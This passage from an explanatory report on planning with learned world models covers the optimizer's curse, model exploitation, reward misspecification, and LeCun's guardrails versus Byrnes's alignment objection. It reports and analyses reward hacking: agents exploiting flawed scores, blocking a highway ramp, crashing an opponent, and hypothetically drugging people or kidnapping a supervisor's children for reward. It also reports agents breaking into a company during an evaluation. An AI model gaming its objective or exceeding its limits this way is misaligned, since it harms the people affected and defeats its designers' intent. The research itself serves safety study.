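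| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 522 | 522 | 165 | 165 |

With more data, the total is lowest at 33 steps instead of 10. But the loss can't exceed 100 in this world, so even the best of these guarantees is very weak. The bound explains the tradeoff but doesn't give a usable horizon.

In experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behaviour. The true discount factor, γₑ, was 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. On average, the best γ for planning rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65, or roughly three steps. The agent moves between states at random in these worlds, so distant consequences depend little on the present action. The best horizon would probably be longer in a maze. Jiang and colleagues also found that an agent can choose its horizon by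 cross-validation, planning with one part of its data and testing the plan on the rest.

Later work supports the same pattern. *POMRL* (2022) found that the best planning horizon gets longer with more data and with better prior knowledge of the world. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) found that shorter horizons may help most when the agent can't see the full state of the world.

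Even with a correct world model, a planner that can run only a limited number of rollouts may choose worse when it looks further ahead, because it has fewer samples of each possible future. Jiang and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search with an accurate model of a game in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. The planner always earned the most at an intermediate depth, and that depth increased as they raised the number of rollouts from 5,000 to 100,000.

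A short horizon hurts performance less when the planner adds a learned estimate of later rewards at the end of its simulation. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared horizons of 1, 5 and 9 steps for such a planner in one simulated navigation task. Five steps clearly beat one, but nine ended up no better than five. Without a useful estimate, a short horizon can hurt much more, as it did in Alrasheed and colleagues' robot tasks with distant goals.

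### When deeper search gives worse decisions

A program can choose moves in a two-player game using minimax. It searches to a fixed depth, scores the positions there with an evaluator, and works backwards, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. Chess programs that search deeper this way generally play better, and for a long time almost everyone assumed the same was true of all games.

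Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that searching further ahead can lead to worse choices. In his trees, every position where the choice matters has m good moves and n bad ones, and the evaluator's mistakes are independent. For almost any evaluator and nearly all values of m and n, the chance of picking a good move approaches m/(m + n), the same as picking at random, as the search gets deeper, unless the search reaches the end of the game. This happens because deeper search makes it increasingly likely that all the moves will receive the same score, so the program has to guess.

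*Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) shows when looking ahead increases error. Suppose a player has two moves, and the evaluator mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, 10% of the time. If both moves lose, the position looks won when the evaluator misjudges at least one of them, with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If one move wins and the other loses, the position looks lost only when the evaluator misjudges the winning move and correctly judges the losing one, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. If both win, it must misjudge both, with probability 1%. So looking one move ahead raises the error above 10% only where every move loses, but any game that both players can win contains such positions.

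The same arithmetic shows why it matters whether neighbouring positions have similar values. Suppose the program looks ahead one move of its own and one of its opponent's, and so reaches four final positions.

| True results of the final positions | True result of the starting position | Chance of misjudging it |
|---|---|---|
| Four wins | win | 3.6% |
| Two wins after one move, a win and a loss after the other | win | 17.3% |
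| A win and a loss after each move | loss | 17.2% |
| Four losses | loss | 2.0% |

Evaluating the starting position directly would give an error of 10%. Search reduces this error when the final positions are all wins or all losses, and increases it when they are mixed. If all four are wins, either move will do, so the better estimate matters only when the program compares this position with others. In chess, neighbouring positions usually have the same outcome, since a player who is a queen ahead is winning in most continuations.

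In *On Game Graph Structure and Its Influence on Pathology*, Nau (1983) studied a class of games in which searching further ahead normally leads to worse moves. He found that this pathology disappeared when different lines of play could lead to the same positions, which makes the values of neighbouring positions more alike. According to Wilson and colleagues, this similarity is the most widely accepted explanation for why most real games are not pathological. The computer scientist Judea Pearl doubted that real games have enough of it, and pointed instead to moves that end the game abruptly, because the program can score those positions almost perfectly. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) traces the pathology to the mathematical models, and shows that a more realistic description of the evaluator's errors is enough to remove it.

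Looking further ahead can also lead to worse choices in real games. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found such situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. *Thinking Too Much* examines the same problem in programs that find paths across the maps of commercial computer games, where deeper search also wastes time.

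One solution is to search selectively. Wilson and colleagues' algorithm estimates the error of each searched value and keeps the direct evaluation wherever that is more reliable. They tested it on 10,000 artificial games with randomly filled boards and an evaluator that was wrong 10% of the time. Of the three methods tested, it was the only one whose decisions didn't get worse as they searched deeper. However, the algorithm requires its evaluator's error rate, which is hard to establish in a real game.

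This suggests that simulating many related futures helps planners when those futures have similar values and the errors in scoring them are largely independent, because the errors can then offset one another. But errors in scoring related futures often occur together. Wilson and colleagues point out that an evaluator that misjudges one position is likely to misjudge the positions that follow from it. If it were always right about all four winning positions in the table or wrong about all four, searching two moves ahead would leave the error at 10% instead of cutting it to 3.6%.

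The delivery robot has the same problem if it simulates ten routes across one bridge. If its world model wrongly shows the bridge open, all ten rollouts succeed, so their agreement is no evidence that the bridge is open. Another rollout would repeat the error, which the robot could correct by looking at the bridge.

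## When the search finds the model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the best predicted score, and a world model's optimistic mistakes raise scores. The chosen plan therefore tends to turn out worse than predicted, even if the model's optimistic and pessimistic mistakes balance out. Model exploitation occurs when a search settles on a plan because the world model wrongly predicts that it will go well.

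### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the delivery robot compares two equally good routes, and its model is equally likely to score each one 1 point too high or 1 point too low, independently of the other. The robot picks the route with the higher score. That score is 1 point too low only if the model underrates both routes, which happens 1 time in 4. Otherwise it is 1 point too high. On average, the winning score is 0.5 points too high, although the model isn't biased for or against either route. With ten routes, the winning score is too high 1,023 times out of 1,024.

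The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, every option is really worth 0, and the estimates follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Let φ(x) be the height of that curve at x, and Φ(x) the probability that a single estimate falls below x. All n estimates fall below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ. The derivative of this, n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, is the probability density of the highest estimate, so the highest estimate averages

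E = ∫ x n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Since the winner is really worth 0, E is also the average disappointment.

| Equally good options | Average disappointment |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 |

The values for 10 and 100 are half the expected gap between the highest and lowest estimates, which is 3.078 and 5.015 respectively (Cook, 2026, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*). The values for the two largest numbers come from the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*).

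The disappointment grows slowly, less than doubling as the number of options goes from 100 to a million. But the formula assumes that the options have independent errors of the same typical size. The cross-entropy method draws each new batch of plans near the best plans in the previous batch, so it can converge on a region where the model is badly wrong.

The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that with three options, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 when the true values are equal to 0.54, 0.21 and 0.07 when they are 1, 2 and 3 apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73%, 92% and 98%. Because of a simulation error, their 2006 paper had given much smaller disappointments of 0.22, 0.05 and 0.00 for the same three gaps.

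Someone who picks an overrated option will be disappointed, but loses nothing if all the options are equally good. The loss comes when some estimates are noisier than others. In a comment on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a reader describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. The first label is 50 and almost exact. For each of the other nine, the reader took the true number of coins and added the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these labels was 60, but all nine boxes held 45 coins. Someone who trusts the labels would therefore pick a box of 45 coins over a box of about 50.

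### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what the chooser already knows about such options. Suppose the true values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the noise in an estimate V has standard deviation σ. The corrected estimate is

m + (V − m) τ² / (τ² + σ²)

For the noisy boxes, σ² is about 66.5. If boxes like these usually hold 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, the formula lowers the label of 60 to about 49, and the box with the exact label is the better choice. If the standard deviation is 8, the formula lowers the label only to 52, and the noisy box is the better choice. So the chooser has to know how much the true values vary, as well as how noisy each estimate is.

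Sometimes the estimates themselves contain that information. The nine noisy labels have a variance of about 71.5, of which the dice account for 66.5, leaving about 5 for real differences between the boxes. With the average label, 48.6, as m, the formula lowers 60 to about 49. Nine boxes allow only a rough estimate, but it leads to the right choice. Statisticians call this approach hierarchical modelling, and according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used it too.

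If every estimate has the same noise, the formula shrinks them all in the same proportion. The chooser then picks the same option as before but expects less from it.

Companies that run many online experiments have a similar problem when they select the most successful ones. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correction of this kind reduced bias more than existing methods did, both in simulations and in tests at Meta. Each experiment comes with a standard error, an estimate of how noisy its result is, but a planner's rollout usually has no such figure. The planner would need an estimate of how wrong its model is likely to be about each plan, and it has the least evidence for this in unfamiliar situations, where the model is often least accurate.

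Another remedy is to evaluate the chosen plan again using evidence from outside the world model, such as the result of carrying out the plan. This new estimate has no upward bias, because it wasn't used to choose the plan. A second rollout from the same model isn't enough, as the bridge example showed, because it can repeat the model's mistake.

### A longer search and a worse plan

Tian and colleagues gathered this kind of evidence for three published world models. They compare planning to making adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network give a wrong answer. For example, they adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier gave a 99% probability that it was a tabby cat. A search for the actions with the best predicted result might find a good plan, or it might find actions whose results the world model wrongly predicts to be good.

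Their main test used a world model called DINO-WM on a task called Wall, in which an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room. The planner ran the cross-entropy method for 30 rounds and scored each plan by the distance between its predicted final state and the goal. Each plan contained 25 actions in blocks of five, and the world model predicted one state per block. After every round, the team ran the planner's current plan in the simulator from the same starting point.

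Across 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% when the team continued to 60. Meanwhile, the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Whenever the team could compare the two plans, the model gave the failing plan the better score.

The team also ran 50 candidate plans from a single round and compared their predicted and real results. In round 10, a plan predicted to end 1 unit closer to the goal than another ended 0.85 units closer on average. By round 20, this had fallen to 0.44 units. The drop is probably because early candidates differ a lot in quality, so even a flawed model can rank them, while later ones are so similar that the model's errors affect the ranking more. The later rounds are therefore close to the case of equally good options, where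 the optimizer's curse is strongest.

The team ran the same test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner that averages many sampled plans, giving more weight to those with better scores. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block, and in Reacher, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. TwoRoom and PointMaze are navigation tasks.

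| Task | World model | Planner | Share of solved problems lost by the final round | Number lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
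| Cube | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| PushT | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. DINO-WM with the cross-entropy method lost half its solved problems on Wall and none on PushT or PointMaze, so the risk depends heavily on the task. The two zeros come from small samples, though, and a planner with a true loss rate of 6% would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of losing none of 50 solved problems.

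Tian and colleagues point out that earlier work, including by Agrawal and colleagues, had described the cross-entropy method as comparatively robust to model errors. Their own results fit that description on some tasks but not others.

### Why the model couldn't recognise bad plans

An obvious safeguard is to reject plans that look suspicious. Tian and colleagues tested several ways to score how suspicious a plan is. They judged each method by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. That probability is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random guessing.

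The predicted distance to the goal scored 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training data scored 47% and 46%. No measure based on the model's predictions scored above 63%. The planner had searched for actions that would make the model predict a realistic arrival at the goal, and it found them whether or not the plan really worked. On Cube, 95% of the failing plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image would be.

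Scores based on the actions did little better. On Wall, many of the failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data, but checking for such actions raised the figure only to 63%. On Cube, almost all the actions were within the normal range, but the search had combined them into sequences that the model mispredicted.

The failures on Wall came from an inconsistency in the training data, which included both camera images and a record of the agent's position. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moved only one. The world model learned both, so it underestimated by half how far an action would change the agent's position. The search then found plans with oversized actions that seemed to end at the goal.

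When the team retrained the model with corrected positions, the success rate of the final plan rose from 39% to 82%, and the share of solved problems it lost fell from 52% to 5%. The same retraining with the original positions gave a success rate of only 42% in a smaller test, so the improvement came from the corrections rather than the extra training.

The study's most dramatic result is therefore largely due to a mistake in one dataset. However, three of the seven badly affected combinations were on other tasks, where Tian and colleagues report no such mistake. The Wall result also shows how easily a planner's designers can miss a fault. The model's validation loss, its average error on recordings held back from training, looked normal, presumably because those recordings contained the same mistake.

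### Average accuracy and useful models

Engineers usually train a world model to minimize its average error, then use it to choose actions. Researchers call the gap between these two aims objective mismatch. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agent may seek out the few states where a mostly accurate model is wrong. An agent may also do well with an inaccurate model if it never reaches the states where the errors matter.

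Suppose a planner chooses among 100 plans, and the best of them is worth 5. One model scores 99 plans correctly but gives a worthless one a score of 10, so its average error is 0.1. A planner using this model picks the worthless plan and gets 0. Another model underrates every plan by 1, so its average error is ten times as large, but a planner using it picks the best plan and gets 5.

Tian and colleagues found a mild case of this on TwoRoom. They cut the world model's validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012 by recalculating some of its internal averages. The planner's success rate barely changed, from 77% to 76%, and the share of solved problems it lost rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

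### Scoring states that could never occur

A flawed world model can also predict a state that is impossible in the real world, and it isn't obvious how the evaluator should score that state. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) describes a simple video game in which a spaceship fires bullets at targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 points for hitting a target, or 20 for hitting it in the middle. The explosion shows which kind of hit it was.

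The world model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of pixels around it. For some pixels of a target, the patch is too small to include the bullet coming from below, so the model predicts a garbled explosion that the real game never produces. Training on real images doesn't teach a reward function how to score such an image, so even one that is perfect for every real state could give it any score. A score of 20 would be best for planning, because the bullet did hit the middle of the target.

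Talvitie proved a bound on the resulting error in a plan's value:

error ≤ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|

Here sₜ is the real state at step t and zₜ is the state the model predicts after the same actions. R is the real reward and R̂ is the evaluator's score. Earlier bounds treated every wrong state as if it led to the largest possible error in reward. With Talvitie's bound, a garbled explosion adds no error if the evaluator gives it 20 points, the same reward the real game would have given.

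The bound also suggests how to train the evaluator. The designer runs the model and the real environment side by side with the same actions, and trains the evaluator to assign each predicted state the reward the real environment gave at that step. Talvitie reports good planning with a flawed model after this training, whereas even "perfect" reward functions could lead to catastrophic failure. The proof covers only environments without chance, and rollouts whose actions don't depend on the state. The evaluator is also fitted to one model's mistakes, so it may need retraining whenever the model changes.

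### Ensembles and penalties

A common approach is to train several world models, called an ensemble, and penalise plans on which their predictions disagree. Tian and colleagues tested this defence on Wall with five models, along with several other remedies.

| Remedy on Wall | Success rate of the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
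| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Check actions against the predicted states | 76% |
| Retrain on positions corrected with the simulator | 82% |
| Retrain on positions read from the images | 85% |

Disagreement between the models reveals only the errors they don't share. If all five had learned from the same mislabelled positions, they would tend to make the same mistake, which may be why the penalty didn't help more. Keeping actions within the normal range lowered the success rate from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom and from 64% to 61% on Cube.

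Eysenbach and colleagues use a penalty that needs only one world model. They add log(p/q) to the agent's score for each transition from one state to the next, where p is the transition's real probability and q is its probability under the model. A transition that the model makes twice as likely as it really is lowers the score by 0.69. They also replace the reward with its logarithm, and prove that the total can't exceed the logarithm of the policy's real expected return, so a policy that scores well must also do well in reality.

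A model trained to maximise the same total is optimistic by design. If two equally likely futures have returns of 1 and 3, the model that maximises the total gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%. The penalty offsets this optimism, so the guarantee still holds.

The true probability p is unknown in practice, so Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real transitions from the model's. If the classifier gives a transition a probability C of being real, the penalty term is log(C / (1 − C)), which is 0 when C is 0.5 and about −2.2 when C is 0.1. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is as good as possible. They found that the penalty helped in simple tests but hurt performance in harder tasks where the agent was still gathering experience, because it discouraged the agent from going where its model was poor and it had the most to learn.

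### Training on the planner's own mistakes

A search leads to situations that the training data don't cover, so it seems natural to collect data from those situations. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with gradient-based planning. They ran the planner's actions in a simulator, recorded what happened, and retrained the world model on the results. They also tried adversarial training, in which they slightly changed recorded states and actions to increase the model's error, then trained the model to predict the recorded outcomes despite the changes.

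| Task | Original model | Trained on the planner's trajectories | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% |

The numbers are success rates with replanning, from 50 problems per task. Agrawal and colleagues first presented both methods as remedies but later concluded that training on the planner's own trajectories was ineffective. The training helped only on PointMaze and didn't narrow the gap between the model's predictions and the simulator's results.

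They think the main problem was that the predicted score had many small dips and peaks. A gradient-based planner gets stuck on these because it improves a plan through small adjustments. Adversarial training smoothed them out, while extra data did not. The result may not carry over to planners that sample plans at random, because they don't get stuck in the same way. Changing the recorded states too much during adversarial training also made the planner worse.

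### Checking actions against predictions

As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose the round-trip check, which tests whether a plan's actions are consistent with its predicted future. They train a small network to infer the actions that led from one state to the next. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises any mismatch with the planned actions.

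The network can't recover each action because the world model predicts only one state per block of five. For example, five equal steps to the right end in the same place as one large step followed by four pauses. The check therefore compares only the total movement in each block. On Wall, a version that tried to recover each action separately raised the success rate to 64%, compared with 76% for the version based on totals.

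The planner minimises the predicted distance plus λ times the mismatch. Suppose a sound plan has a predicted distance of 0.3 and a mismatch of 0.1, while a bad plan has a predicted distance of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.5. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.4 and 0.6, so the planner picks the sound plan. With λ below 0.5, it picks the bad one. The check doesn't have to identify every bad plan, but to reject one in favour of a sound plan, λ times the difference in mismatch must exceed the bad plan's advantage in predicted distance.

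The check added at most 3.1% to planning time and required no change to the world model. It raised the success rate from 64% to 79% on Cube and, with MPPI and JEPA-WM, from 56% to 94% on Wall. On Reacher, where the effects of a block of actions don't simply add up, the rate rose only from 37% to 41%.

Planners that had lost few solved problems did not improve significantly with the check, and some did worse. With JEPA-WM on PushT, for example, the success rate fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many solved problems a planner loses before adding the check. The measurement requires about 50 trial problems and a way to carry out the plans. Even with the check, a longer search could lower the success rate, which on Wall fell from 76% after 30 rounds to 65% after 60.

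The check also compares the plan only with the model's predictions, not with the world. If the delivery robot's model wrongly shows a bridge as open, the planned movements will match the predicted crossing, and the plan will pass.

### Replanning and real outcomes

Replanning does bring in evidence from the world, because the agent plans again from wherever it has ended up. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and then replans. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan raised this to 88%. With the round-trip check the total was 89%, so replanning removed almost all of the check's advantage. On Cube, the check still helped, raising the success rate from 70% with replanning alone to 81%.

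Replanning helps only if the agent can recover from its first mistake, which a Sokoban player often can't. The new search uses the same world model, so it may find the same error from the new starting point. High success rates with replanning can hide how often a single search goes wrong.

A model-free learner, by contrast, corrects the overestimates that affect its behaviour. If it overrates an action, it tends to choose that action, and the real outcome then lowers the stored value. It may never correct an underestimate, though, as the example of the unpredictable left arm showed.

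The optimizer's curse still affects model-free learning. In the learning rule at the start of this report, V(s′) is the highest stored value in the new state. If that state has ten actions, all worth 0, and their stored values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, V(s′) will average 1.54, and the learner will pass some of this excess back to earlier states. One remedy, which Eysenbach and colleagues also use, is to learn two estimates of each value and use the lower one.

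The planner usually considers far more options between real outcomes. With independent errors of the same size, the best of four stored values looks about 1.03 too good, while the best of the 9,000 rollouts in a 30-round search looks about 3.8 too good. A planner that updates its world model can learn more from each failure, because finding the bridge closed lowers the score of every route that crosses it. But the next search may find another error that no real outcome has exposed yet. The planners that Tian and colleagues tested had fixed world models, so they couldn't learn from the failures they met.

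Finding errors through real outcomes can be slow or harmful, and a planner with a good enough model can avoid some of that. But when a policy practices entirely inside a world model, as Dreamer 4's does, no real outcomes correct it if it learns to exploit the model's errors. Dreamer 4 penalizes its policy for moving too far from human play, which probably helps by keeping it near situations the world model was trained on.

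## Accurate prediction with the wrong evaluation

A planner with a perfect world model will still choose badly if its evaluator scores the wrong thing. Suppose a delivery robot's evaluator counts only speed, but the robot's owner also cares about damage. The true value of a trip is then its speed minus the damage it does. A narrow search covers only routes along the road, while a wider one also includes a shortcut through a street market.

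| Search | Best-scoring plan | Speed (the score) | Damage | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | stay on the road | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Wider | drive through the market | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The wider search raises the score from 3 to 10 and lowers the true worth from 3 to −10. The world model predicts the broken stalls correctly, but the evaluator gives them no weight. This differs from model exploitation, in which a plan turns out worse than the model predicted. Everything in the market happens as predicted, so replanning and better training data don't help.

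A wider search can also find a better plan using the same flawed score. If it had found an empty back street with a speed of 5, both the score and the true worth would have risen. Problems arise when plans get the highest scores because of something the evaluator leaves out.

Giving damage some weight helps, but the weight has to be more accurate when the search is wider. Suppose the evaluator subtracts 0.5 points for each unit of damage, half of what it should. The market plan then scores 0, and the robot stays on the road. But if a wider search finds a plan with a speed of 30 and damage of 50, the robot picks it because it scores 5, although its true value is −20. An owner who had tested only the earlier searches would have had no warning.

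### Optimising a flawed score harder

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave agents flawed rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control. They then made the agents more capable, for example by enlarging their networks or training them for longer. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

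In one simulation, a car has to join a busy highway. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car merge, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so the others didn't have to slow down. Suppose nine cars are travelling at 100 km/h and would have to slow to 80 to let in a tenth. Merging gives an average of 80, but leaving the tenth car stationary gives 90. Some such changes in behaviour came abruptly at a certain level of capability, so they were hard to predict from the results of weaker agents.

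Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human judgement, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and checked them with the large one. One of their methods, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The large model's score followed the formula

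true score = d (α − βd), where d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n )

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score rises and then falls as d increases.

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2 | 1 |
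| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Reward models that were larger or trained on more data allowed more optimisation before the true score fell. A flawed score can therefore be useful for a limited search, such as picking the best of eight proposals from a robot's policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) attributes the decline to a broken correlation. Designers choose a flawed score because it usually tracks true worth in ordinary behaviour, but optimisation takes the agent into situations where it no longer does. The paper recommends penalising an agent for reaching situations that a trusted policy rarely reaches, which worked better in its tests than the standard penalty on unusual actions. The delivery robot, for example, takes a usual action in an unusual situation when it drives forward between market stalls.

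In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had the agent optimise one step at a time, and replaced the reward from later steps with an overseer's judgement of where each step is heading. The agent gains nothing by preparing an exploit that would increase its reward later, unless the overseer approves of the preparation. In their experiments, this prevented multi-step exploits that ordinary training produced. But the agent also misses good plans if the overseer cannot recognise their early steps as useful.

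### LeCun's guardrails

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who chairs the company AMI Labs, wants to deal with flawed scores by adding safety terms to the planner. He thinks this would make planners safer than current AI agents. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying that almost none of those agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous".

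LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, sets out the design. The planner minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. A task cost measures how far the last predicted state is from the goal, and guardrail costs penalise danger in every predicted state along the way:

C = C_task(s_H) + Σ C_guard(s_k), with k running from 1 to H

Checking the whole trajectory matters because a plan can end well and still do harm along the way. A kitchen robot could swing a knife past a child on its way to the sink and still end in a safe state. When a planner works at several levels, for example by first choosing a train to the airport and then the steps to the station, LeCun applies guardrails at each level.

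He calls such systems safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers fine-tune language models on examples of good answers, but he says in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, that there is always a long tail of prompts the examples don't cover. A guardrail scores every plan when the agent is choosing, even in a situation the designers never saw. Later training can't change the guardrails, so the agent can't gradually learn to disregard them.

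The Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步* reports a stricter version from a 2026 interview, in which the planner discards every plan that violates a safety constraint and then picks the remaining plan that comes closest to the goal. If guardrails are instead penalties added to the task objective, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them.

A strict constraint is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain, since almost every plan carries some risk. In LeCun's slides, the planner can consider either the average case or the worst case. Suppose the market shortcut scores 10 for speed but has a 1% chance of causing damage scored at 500. On average it is worth 10 − 5 = 5, which beats the road's 3, but in the worst case it is worth −490. A worst-case planner would therefore take the road, but if its world model also included a tiny chance of a fatal crash there, it would stay at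 the depot.

LeCun accepts that an incomplete objective is dangerous, but he disagrees with his critics about whether engineers can write the missing terms. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he says a powerful machine with no constraints on its objective would do damaging things to achieve it, and he compares constraints to the laws that restrain people.

Engineers can probably write adequate guardrails in some of the fields where AMI Labs wants to work. Conffab's *AMI Labs real world real intelligence* reproduces a company statement that mentions industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. A chemical plant has a maximum safe temperature and sensors to measure it, so a guardrail can be one line of code. A rule such as "Don't harm the people in the market" is much harder to write as code.

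LeCun takes a similar view of recent accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed sandboxes, and that the incidents were "totally preventable". He said in Seoul on 12 October that better system architecture and safety engineering could control these risks, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 金融界.

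The break-in supports LeCun's complaint about weak containment, but his account of it also fits the worry about incomplete scores. If the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, the request left out something important, much as the robot's score left out damage. The incident doesn't test the guardrails LeCun proposes, because the agents didn't use his design.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write the built-in cost for a capable agent acting in the real world. His post examines the 2022 paper behind LeCun's design, which has an unchangeable "intrinsic cost", similar to inborn drives, and a trainable critic that forecasts future costs. Pain and hunger raise the intrinsic cost, while praise from people and the joy of people nearby lower it. But the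 paper doesn't explain how a program would recognise joy.

Byrnes suggests one way to build it. People could watch video from the robot and rate each frame for how happy nearby humans are, whether they are praising the robot, and whether they are in pain. The designers would then train a network to predict these ratings, freeze it, and install it as part of the cost.

Suppose the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, and they thank it constantly. The frozen network might give this scene the highest scores for joy, praise and company, and a score of zero for pain. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that the robot wouldn't do this, but he doesn't claim that it certainly would, since an agent may not want something it has never experienced.

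This agent's frozen network must score scenes unlike any that people rated, and its critic must predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Errors in either can lead the planner to choose a bad plan even when the world model is right.

The agent's search makes these mistakes matter more. Suppose the network greatly overrates one scene in a million. A test on 10,000 random scenes has only a 1% chance of including one of them. A planner that considers ten million scenes will find about ten and rank them near the top, because it ranks by score. Byrnes imagines a robot that enjoys videos of happy people and starts to make its own. While editing, it discovers that certain textures score far higher than any real smile.

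Byrnes restated the objection in July 2026 in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, which sorts the scores that people usually propose into three groups. Some would be terrible if an agent pursued them without restraint. For example, an agent rewarded each time a supervisor presses an "approve" button could earn the reward by being helpful, but it could also kidnap the supervisor's children to get the button pressed. Other proposals, such as a reward for "flourishing", are too vague to turn into code. The third group uses a trained network as the judge. Byrnes expects that a clever person with years to practise would learn to trick a language model into giving high marks, and that a strong search would do the same.

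A program that evolved to play tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board requested moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. The designer had set the scoring correctly for ordinary play but hadn't thought of this way to win.

Byrnes excludes current language models from his claim because he thinks they mostly choose actions by imitating people. He also says a solution probably exists, because most people are not ruthless, so the brain's reward function must produce kindness. He thinks nobody yet knows how it does this.

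### Replies to the objection

A reader commented on Byrnes's first post that LeCun's cost would score the world model's internal states, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the frozen network's task easier. But people would then have to rate states they may not be able to read. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its states could change while the cost stays the same.

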